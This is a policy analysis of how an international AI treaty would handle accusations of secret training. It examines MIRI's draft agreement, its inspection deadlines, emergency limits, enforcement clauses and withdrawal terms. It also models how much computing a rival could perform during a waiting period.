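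Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue was held on time. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

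None of this covers claims that AI training must stop, because the United States and China have not announced a level of AI at which it must. According to The Straits Times, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the two countries later made an agreement that allowed such claims, an incident report could be used as evidence for one.

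### What the fullest draft agreement would ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Four of its researchers wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft agreement with notes on each article. They also sketch a hypothetical six-stage path to the agreement. The second stage includes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials, much like the one announced in September.

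At that stage the two governments would also notify each other before their largest training runs. Once a year they would exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems, with the locations and capacities of the data centres. These steps would help more in a later dispute than an incident channel would, because officials who noticed an unfamiliar data centre could check whether it was on the list.

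The full agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

The ban would apply from the start, so no state would have to claim that AI had reached a dangerous level for training to stop. Most disputes would be about whether someone had broken the limits or whether to change them. The MIRI researchers describe their text as illustrative and their numbers as guesses.

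### Five days to answer a complaint

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with a technical body under a director-general to carry out its work. The draft's articles on disputes and inspections set out these steps:

1. A party with a concern notifies the state it is worried about, and tells the director-general and the Council. The concern can be about an ambiguous situation as well as a suspected violation.
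2. The other state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council for help. The Council can order more documents from the technical body or hold closed technical sessions. It has no deadline.
4. The Council can approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
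5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force and other "Protective Actions".

The five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and the MIRI researchers think it may need to be shorter. A state in a hurry can request an inspection without first making a complaint. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could enter the site about a day later.

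The Council might not agree, however. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and any new decision, including approval of an inspection, would need consensus. China could inspect a suspected American data centre only if the United States agreed. The researchers modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out their most important feature, that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

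Like the American and Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, the Council could not rule against either of its two members in a dispute between them. It would have an advantage over the commission because the technical body would have inspectors at declared data centres. But those inspectors would help less with challenge inspections, which are mainly for sites that a government has not declared.

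The MIRI researchers think an agreement is viable only if both countries join, and they expect each to insist on checking the other for itself. Their draft therefore requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments, so that each would still judge for itself but with more evidence.

This could discourage others from sharing what they know. A British intelligence agency that told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre would in effect also be telling the Chinese government. The same article provides for protecting whistleblowers' identities, but a description of the site might by itself reveal who supplied it.

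The draft would leave the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to judge each other, but the Council would have much more power over every other country. If the two agreed, they could order an inspection in France or India, neither of which would have a vote.

### Urgent changes that lapse after 30 days

The closest thing to a halt claim in the MIRI draft is the director-general's power to change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. A change takes effect immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but it needs the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

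The technical body can test models that developers have trained within the limits. If tests showed that a permitted run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP had produced a system that could do AI research by itself, the director-general could lower the limit that day, so dangerous training would not continue while governments argued. Unlike a state that wants to hold back a rival, the director-general would have no AI companies to protect. If the alarm proved false, developers would have lost only a month.

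The main weakness of the MIRI draft is that an emergency limit lapses if the Council does not agree to it within 30 days. A government whose companies wanted to keep training AI models could therefore end the limit by withholding its approval. By contrast, United Nations sanctions on Iran came back in 2025 because the Security Council failed to stop them.

Either government might be able to cancel an emergency change before the 30 days are up, because another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for urgent ones. The clauses could also be read as protecting the change for the full 30 days, but the first reading fits better with the researchers' notes, where they write that the technical body's quick decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". On that reading, the emergency power works only while both governments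 accept its use.

### A second version with majority votes

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website has its own version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both versions set the same time limits: 36 hours, five days, 24 hours, 30 days and twelve months. The enforcement articles are also nearly identical, and the main difference is who decides.

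| | MIRI paper | Book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Fifteen: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Every member must agree | A majority is enough |
| Keeping an emergency rule after 30 days | Every member must agree | If 24 hours of talks bring no consensus, a majority of those voting is enough |
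| Reviewing a Protective Action | The Council | The Council, which reports to a conference of all the parties |
| Passing all information to Washington and Beijing | Required | No such rule |

An accused great power could lose a vote, because the body would have fifteen members and decide by majority. The United States would have one vote on whether inspectors could enter an American site, the same as any elected member. It could still object to individual inspectors, because both versions require the inspected state to approve the team. Lists agreed in advance would limit these objections.

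The website version is better at settling disputes, but it is hard to see why the United States or China would accept it. Both have vetoes in the Security Council and would be giving up a similar power on a matter they consider vital. The features of the paper's version that might persuade them to sign also let them block any finding against themselves.

The website version also gives its agency a more direct way to stop training. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe to continue. The pause would have no fixed expiry date and would amount to a halt claim by an international agency. Developers would also have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting it. They could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend the review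 as often as it liked.

### Acting on "credible evidence"

The enforcement article, which the book's website also presents separately as *Article XII*, lets a party take Protective Actions against a state or other actor, even one that is not a party to the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting party needs "credible evidence" that the target is working to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to.

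No court or council has to decide beforehand whether the evidence is credible, so the acting state decides for itself. The definitions in both versions make that decision easier by treating any unauthorized AI development above the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show only that a training run exceeded the limits, not what the developers intended. A secret run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would count as such an attempt.

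The article does attach duties to the decision, but many of them are flexible:

| What the acting state has to do | Can it skip or delay this? |
|---|---|
| Have credible evidence | No, but it assesses the evidence itself |
| Keep the action necessary and proportionate | No, but it also makes the first judgment on this |
| Try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council | Yes, in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" |
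| Minimize harm to civilians | It must do so "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| Publish a statement when the action begins | It can wait until "security permits", with no latest date |
| Accept a review by the Executive Council | No, but the review may come after the damage |

The list does not include asking the accused state for an explanation. The dispute procedure, which allows five days for an answer, is in a separate article, and the enforcement article does not require a state to use it first, even when there is no emergency. The MIRI researchers hope the short deadlines will make governments willing to wait for a ruling. They also accept that no agreement can stop a party from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its own security. That is true, but a treaty can still hold a state accountable afterwards for acting without asking for an explanation,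 and this one does not.

The website version oddly requires no notice before a government bombs another country's AI chips, although it requires 14 days' notice before a government transfers chips, even within its own country, so that the agency can observe.

The emergency exception could easily become the usual route. Each day of a training run brings the developer closer to a finished model, so an accuser could nearly always argue that it had no time for sanctions. The draft does not define an emergency or require the acting state to explain why it thought there was one. The paper's wording may weaken the duty further. In the website version, Protective Actions "shall be preceded" by other approaches, and lawyers usually read "shall" as binding. In the paper, they "are preceded" by them, which a government could read as a description of what normally happens.

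The requirements for the public statement are stricter in one way than those for the letters that states send to the Security Council after using force. The acting state has to identify the activities and assets it is targeting, name the conditions under which it will stop, and promise to stop when they are met. The American letter of March 2026 about Iran identified no targets, so it would not have met these requirements. But the statement need not include evidence, so a government could meet every requirement without giving anyone a reason to believe the accusation.

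The later review has the same weakness as the inspections. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the Council would have to consider whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. In the paper's version, a finding against the United States would apparently need American consent. In the website version, a majority could decide and every party would be informed, but a critical report would not undo the damage.

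Both versions also require the parties not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative or to retaliate against them. This could stop a limited strike from starting a war if everyone agreed that the target had cheated. A government that was innocent, or said it was, would rely on its own judgment to argue that the strike did not meet the article's conditions and that it was free to respond.

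The legal basis for this is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. States that joined the agreement have arguably accepted the risk, but countries outside it have not, and the Charter takes priority over other treaties. The researchers cite two precedents: Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states sometimes act this way, but not whether the law allows it.

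The researchers defend spelling out the use of force on the grounds that governments would probably consider it anyway, and that written limits would make misuse less likely and the threat clearer to potential violators. This is a fair defence of the limits on purpose, such as the ban on using an action as a pretext for regime change. It is a weaker defence of the missing steps, because a clear threat of force is compatible with a duty to ask questions first.

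### Twelve months to leave

The MIRI draft has the same test for withdrawal as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but requires twelve months' notice. Unlike that treaty, it does not require the departing state to describe the extraordinary events that led it to leave. The other parties would therefore have a year to persuade the state to stay but might not know its reasons for leaving.

During that year, the departing state must also cooperate with inspectors so that they can certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must remove its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. Even after withdrawing, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

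These terms would deter a government from leaving lightly, but they would also give a government that had decided to build more powerful AI a strong reason to avoid the withdrawal clause. It could train the AI in secret, or accuse another party of a serious breach and announce that it was suspending the agreement. The withdrawal article has no rules on suspension, so the accuser could try to rely on the Vienna Convention, which normally requires three months' notice and does not require any party to give up its chips. To stop governments from avoiding the twelve-month requirement this way, a drafter would have to cover suspension too.

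The researchers acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent, citing North Korea as an example. They list stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could keep important equipment in third countries. These measures would work even if the departing state refused to cooperate. But a government that controlled such a switch could act on a mistaken suspicion within minutes, so the switch would need rules on notice and evidence.

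### Plan A, and waiting rules for companies

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a proposal called Plan A in 2026. One criticism of the proposal is that it lacks decision procedures. This is a serious objection if governments are meant to act on the plan, because when a treaty does not settle who decides, each state judges for itself.

Proposals can reasonably leave details, such as whether a period is five days or ten, for governments to work out once they want a deal. The MIRI researchers say something similar about the numbers in their own draft. But the choice between consensus and majority voting determines whether the United States or China could ever lose a dispute, and perhaps whether either would sign, so leaving it until later would postpone the hardest part of the negotiation.

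Companies may have to follow waiting rules before states do. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined domestic legislation that would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days. Neither rule would apply to a government that suspected another country of cheating. A waiting period is easier to enforce against a company because its government can fine it or stop its training runs, and nobody has that power over the United States or China.

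## Could a rival use the waiting time to race ahead?

How much a rival could gain from a waiting period depends on how many chips it has, how long the wait lasts and how far its training had got before anyone noticed. A data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips would take about seven hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the most detailed draft agreement, so any practical notice period would be too long to prevent that. But American AI models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. A five-day wait would put little of that lead at risk, while a four-month wait could erase more than half of it. Stopping the suspect chips while inspectors examine them would protect the accuser better than a shorter deadline, if the accuser knows where the chips are.

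### What each side can do during the wait

A guilty state can use a warning in several ways, some of which take minutes and others weeks:

- It can keep training. The gain grows with every day and jumps when the model is finished.
- It can hide evidence. Deleting the records of a training run takes minutes. Moving thousands of chips takes much longer, and satellites may see the trucks.
- It can copy the model's weights to another place. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a model with about a trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, they would fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send them elsewhere in less than half an hour.
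- It can prepare for an attack, for example by moving air defences to the site or spreading the chips among several buildings.

A shorter notice period gives a rival less time to continue training a model or remove chips, but it does almost nothing to prevent copying, because even an hour is enough to copy the model. A government that plans to destroy a data centre should therefore assume that the model will survive and that the attack will destroy only the chips.

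The accuser can also use the wait to prepare training data, test its code on small runs that the agreement allows, and connect idle chips, so that it can restart on the day the wait ends. Finke describes a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date. Developers who expect no renewal would prepare beforehand, so the limits might have to cover preparations too, and those limits would be harder to enforce.

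A government may make such preparations in good faith. If it can restart quickly, it loses less by waiting, so it may be more willing to let inspectors finish. But the accused state cannot see that motive, so it may conclude that the accusation was a pretext and start preparing as well.

During talks over a halt claim, nobody even has to cheat, because every developer can lawfully continue training until the talks end.

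### How much computing fits into a waiting period

The MIRI draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, which it rates at 990 trillion FLOP per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they reach 40 per cent of this speed. Then 100,000 chips perform

100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

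At that rate they pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters and for the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. The second column summarizes the MIRI researchers' view of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| H100-class chips | Could others find them? | Time to pass 10^23 FLOP | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP |
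|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | Yes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored is sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips could perform only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is far below the main limit of 10^24 FLOP but twice the 10^23 limit on further training, so a patient violator could break the lower limit without owning a cluster that it had to declare. The MIRI researchers make more generous assumptions, with 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Sixteen chips would then pass the lower limit in about ten weeks and the main limit in two years.

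The lower limit also matters because a state that wanted to cheat could download an existing model and improve it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best of these models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

In a five-day wait, a rival with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost enough to repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In 120 days, the rival could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 3.5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 3, released in early 2025.

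But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, because methods improve. DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth as much computing to train as GPT-4 and came out less than two years later. Yet it scored 139 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, while the original GPT-4 scored 126. A violator using current methods could probably train a much better model than GPT-4 in five days.

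The largest data centres are also now bigger than this example. Finke refers to frontier data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, or a billion watts. If each H100-class chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. They would pass 10^24 FLOP in an hour and reach about 1.2 × 10^26 in five days. This rough estimate is probably low, since newer chips do more work for the same power.

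### What a delay could do to the American lead

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 (range: four to 14 months). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

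Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, says the gap "has effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a small difference in scores can still take months to close. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in late 2025 and Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of about 6 per cent. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closing the 9-point gap would take more than seven months.

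The gap can also vary by subject. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models in preliminary tests of cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the overall gap was "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

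The next table uses the seven-month average. It assumes that the accuser makes no progress while the violator, with 100,000 chips, improves its models as fast as the leading companies normally do.

| Wait | Computing done by 100,000 chips | Gain in index points | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 | 2% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 | 14% |
| 120 days | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 | 56% |
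| 12 months | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 14 | More than all of it |

These shares are probably too high for a secret project, which would have fewer people and chips than a whole national industry, but they could be too low if the project made a breakthrough. The points may also understate recent progress. In early 2026 a four-month lag equaled 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests models were improving faster than 14 points a year.

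If the United States were the violator, the same delay would widen its lead over China. A Chinese government already seven months behind might find a four-month wait even harder to accept than an American one would, because it would start the wait without a lead and could sooner fall too far behind to catch up.

### Why Finke proposes four months

Finke bases a notice period for withdrawal on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China have signed an agreement that caps the computing used in each training run. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the cap allows and starts building a data centre to house them. The signatories need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead.

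The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest actual construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, which is the figure Finke uses. If a signatory gives notice when an outsider starts building, it will be free to train by the time the outsider can switch on its chips. The signatory should then train a model at least as quickly as the outsider, because it already has a working data centre.

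The result depends on several assumptions:

- The signatories learn of the project when construction starts. If they find out two months later, a four-month notice period leaves them two months behind.
- They cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchase of chips. Finke notes that good monitoring of chips might make this assumption wrong, and the signatories could then afford a longer notice period.
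- Building does not get faster. If construction took two months, the same reasoning would give a notice period of two months.
- The cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. An outsider could build a smaller centre sooner.

Better algorithms would weaken both of the last two assumptions. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by about 30 per cent in four months, and after two years an outsider would need a data centre only a ninth as powerful. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a jump like that, an outsider might be able to use a data centre it already had, in which case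 no notice period based on construction time would be short enough.

Four months is therefore a poor guide to how long an accuser should wait when another party to the agreement is cheating. A party that runs permitted AI services already has the buildings, power and chips, and could start a banned run the same day it decides to. Finke's proposal concerns a visible competitor outside the agreement, and Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

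### When waiting is worth the risk

A simple model can separate the considerations. The numbers here are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. Suppose that a government considers acting on an accusation, and let

- p be the probability that the accusation is true,
- q be the probability that waiting exposes a false accusation,
- F be the cost of acting on a false accusation, and
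- H be the cost of waiting when the accusation is true.

Waiting helps only if the accusation is false and the wait reveals this, which saves (1 − p) × q × F on average. It does harm if the accusation is true, at an average cost of p × H. So waiting pays when

(1 − p) × q × F > p × H.

Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure of its accusation, expects a wait to expose half of all false accusations, and puts the harm from a mistaken attack at 100. Waiting then prevents an expected harm of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. It is the better choice if 0.7 × H is less than 15, so H, the harm from delay when the accusation is true, must be below about 21. Even a fairly confident government should therefore wait if the delay would do less than about a fifth as much harm as a mistaken attack.

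The model so far assumes that a wait never clears a guilty state. In practice, inspectors might accept a false explanation. Let r be the probability of that when the accusation is true, and M the cost of leaving a real violation unanswered. Waiting now pays when

(1 − p) × q × F > p × [(1 − r) × H + r × M].

Each row of the next table changes one thing, except the last two, which also set M at 200, twice the loss from a mistaken attack.

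| Case | Waiting pays if H is below |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 21 |
| The government is 90 per cent sure | 5.6 |
| The government is 50 per cent sure | 50 |
| The wait exposes only 10 per cent of false accusations | 4.3 |
| The planned act is easy to undo, so F is 10 | 2.1 |
| Inspectors wrongly clear 5 per cent of real violations | 12 |
| Inspectors wrongly clear 10 per cent of real violations | 1.6 |

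The last row is the most worrying for a drafter. On these numbers, if inspectors clear more than about 11 per cent of real violations, even a short wait is worse than not waiting. This holds only if the government treats a clearance as final. A mistaken clearance does less harm if the government keeps watching the site.

What happens during the wait also matters more than its length. Suppose each day of waiting on a real violation causes 1 unit of harm. A two-day wait with an inspection that exposes half of all false accusations prevents 15 units of harm on average and causes 1.4. A thirty-day exchange of diplomatic letters that exposes only a tenth of them prevents 3 and causes 21.

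The model has several limitations. Nobody can measure p, and a government under pressure will tend to overestimate it. The damage from delay is also not the same every day, since the last day of a training run, when the developer gets its finished AI model, may matter more than the previous month. In the model, acting on a true accusation stops the training, but in practice a strike or a sanction might not.

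F also differs between governments. A state that wants to resume training may lose nothing by acting on a false accusation, and may even gain. Its F would then be zero or less, and it would never benefit from waiting, though acting might do enormous harm to everyone else. The parties therefore have a reason to fix the waiting period before any dispute begins, when none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

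### Four ways to make waiting safer

Stopping the chips while the talks go on lowers H directly, because training does not continue. The MIRI draft already has a rule that could serve this purpose. If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are doing something banned, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off.

Switching off a data centre also cuts off everyone who uses its permitted services, which gives an innocent state a reason to resist. A gentler standstill might slow the connections between the chips instead. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the data centre could keep serving its users but not train a large new model. This would stop working if someone learned to train well over slow connections, and the draft restricts research on training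 methods that could escape monitoring.

A standstill should also cover storage drives and records, since a state that turns off its chips can still delete its logs. The accusing state has to remain under the halt too.

The parties would need to limit accusations too. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. If each one triggered a five-day standstill, hostile governments could disrupt a rival's data centres for 100 days a year.

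An accuser can ask for entry at once and withhold its detailed reasons until inspectors are inside. The accused then has one day to prepare instead of five. A day is still enough for 100,000 chips to perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and far more than enough to copy a model, but it is too short to empty a large data centre without anyone noticing. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster at declared sites within 12 hours from an international airport.

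**Destructive acts should have a longer waiting period.** In the model, a government should wait much longer before an act with an F of 100 than before one with an F of 10. An agreement could let a party block a chip shipment after a day or two, but require a completed inspection before it bombs anything. The drawback is that a guilty state benefits most from a warning when the planned act is an attack.

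A government that resumes training and then stops again keeps what it has gained, so drafters should treat a restart as irreversible when they set the length of the waiting period.

A treaty could let a state act first and explain later under an emergency measure that expires after 30 days, like the one in the MIRI draft. Such a measure works well for stopping computation but badly for starting it. A government that resumed training on 100,000 chips for 30 days would perform about 10^26 FLOP, five times the total used to train GPT-4, and would keep the results after its permission expired.

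All four remedies let both sides keep large numbers of chips. The MIRI researchers also considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, so others would have time for long talks. The researchers chose to keep the chips because they think monitoring is feasible and want people to be able to keep using existing AI.

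### A false alarm

The two cases that follow are invented and use one timetable, with intervals borrowed from the MIRI draft:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The accuser names a site and gives brief grounds. A standstill begins there, and the accuser stays under the halt |
| Hour 24 | Inspectors enter. If the accused refuses, the accuser may take reversible steps at once |
| Day 5 | The accused gives a full answer, and the inspectors report. If doubt remains, the accuser may take reversible steps |
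| Day 35 | Those steps lapse unless the inspectors have confirmed a violation. Only a confirmed violation allows a restart or an attack |

State A sees a building in State B that draws enough power for 10,000 chips and is missing from B's register of large clusters. A is alarmed because that many chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. In fact, the chips run an ordinary chatbot, and B's officials recorded the wrong address when they moved them there from another data centre.

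At hour 0, B slows the connections between the chips, and the chatbot stays online. At hour 24, the inspectors count 10,000 chips, and within a few hours they match the serial numbers to B's register, which shows where the chips came from. To find out what the chips were used for in the weeks before they arrived, the inspectors still need the operator's logs and have to rerun samples of the recorded work.

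If the logs are complete, the inspectors can probably clear the site by day 5. B has lost a little computing time and some privacy, and A has avoided a serious mistake. If A had been free to restart at hour 0 with 100,000 chips of its own, it would have performed 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the time the inspectors cleared the site. B might have restarted in response, and both would have kept the results.

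Each remedy can still go wrong. The standstill harms an innocent state if it has to switch the chips off completely, for example because they handle medical or military work that inspectors may not see. The inspection is inconclusive if B kept poor records. In that case A may block chip shipments on day 5, and the measure lapses on day 35 without anyone having shown that B was innocent. Automatic expiry limits the damage, but A might go on suspecting B and accuse it again the following month. The long waiting period before an attack works only if A respects it, and A may not if it expects the run to finish any day.

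### A real violation

Now suppose the building looks the same, but B has been using its 10,000 chips for a secret 90-day training run. A notices on day 60. By then B has performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times the limit and roughly as much as GPT-4's training took.

At hour 0, B learns that A has found the site. Within the hour it copies the unfinished model to a portable drive, then deletes what records it can and loads a chatbot onto the chips. When the inspectors arrive, they find 10,000 unregistered chips running a chatbot for users, just as they did in the false alarm. This time, however, the logs are missing or do not match the site's power use. An inspector who accepted B's story about a technical fault would clear a guilty state, and B could finish the model elsewhere with less fear of another accusation.

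B might instead ignore the standstill and refuse entry. A could then still detect continued training from space by the heat the building gave off. Each extra day would add less than 2 per cent to the computing B had already done, and five days would add about 8 per cent, but thirty days would let B finish training. Most of the harm came from the 60 days before A noticed, so finding the site a month earlier would have helped A far more than cutting the answer period from five days to one.

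This calculation depends on when A notices the run. If the run had been on day 88, B would have finished its model during a five-day wait. A can't know which day the run is on. It can only estimate this by comparing the site's power use and the date the site first appeared with what a large run would need.

How much A loses by waiting also depends on how many chips it has. With 100,000, ten times as many as B has at the site, A could match 60 days of B's computing in six. A government with that many chips can wait for the inspectors because it could quickly match the computing B did in the meantime, though it could not make up a lead that came from a new method this way. A government with fewer chips than the violator could not catch up like this and would have more reason to act early.

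The remedies have different weaknesses in this case. The standstill depends on B obeying it until inspectors are inside, and it comes too late to stop the copying. Inspection works only if B lets the team in and the team is hard to fool. Reversible steps such as blocking shipments will not stop a run that uses chips B already has, although they may persuade B that continuing is not worth the harm to itself. The emergency measures may lapse on day 35 while the inspectors are still arguing over missing logs, and B gains from every rule that treats an unproven violation as no violation. A treaty could reduce that advantage by making it a violation in itself to refuse entry or to destroy records after notice.

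The timetable also depends on A being able to name a building. The MIRI researchers are unsure whether anyone could find 1,000 hidden chips, which could do as much computing in four months as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If A had only an informant's word that such a cluster existed somewhere in B, inspectors wouldn't know where to go or which chips to stop. B would deny having the cluster, whether or not it did. A would then have to either live with the suspicion or give up the halt, and a longer wait would help only if A used the time to find the site.
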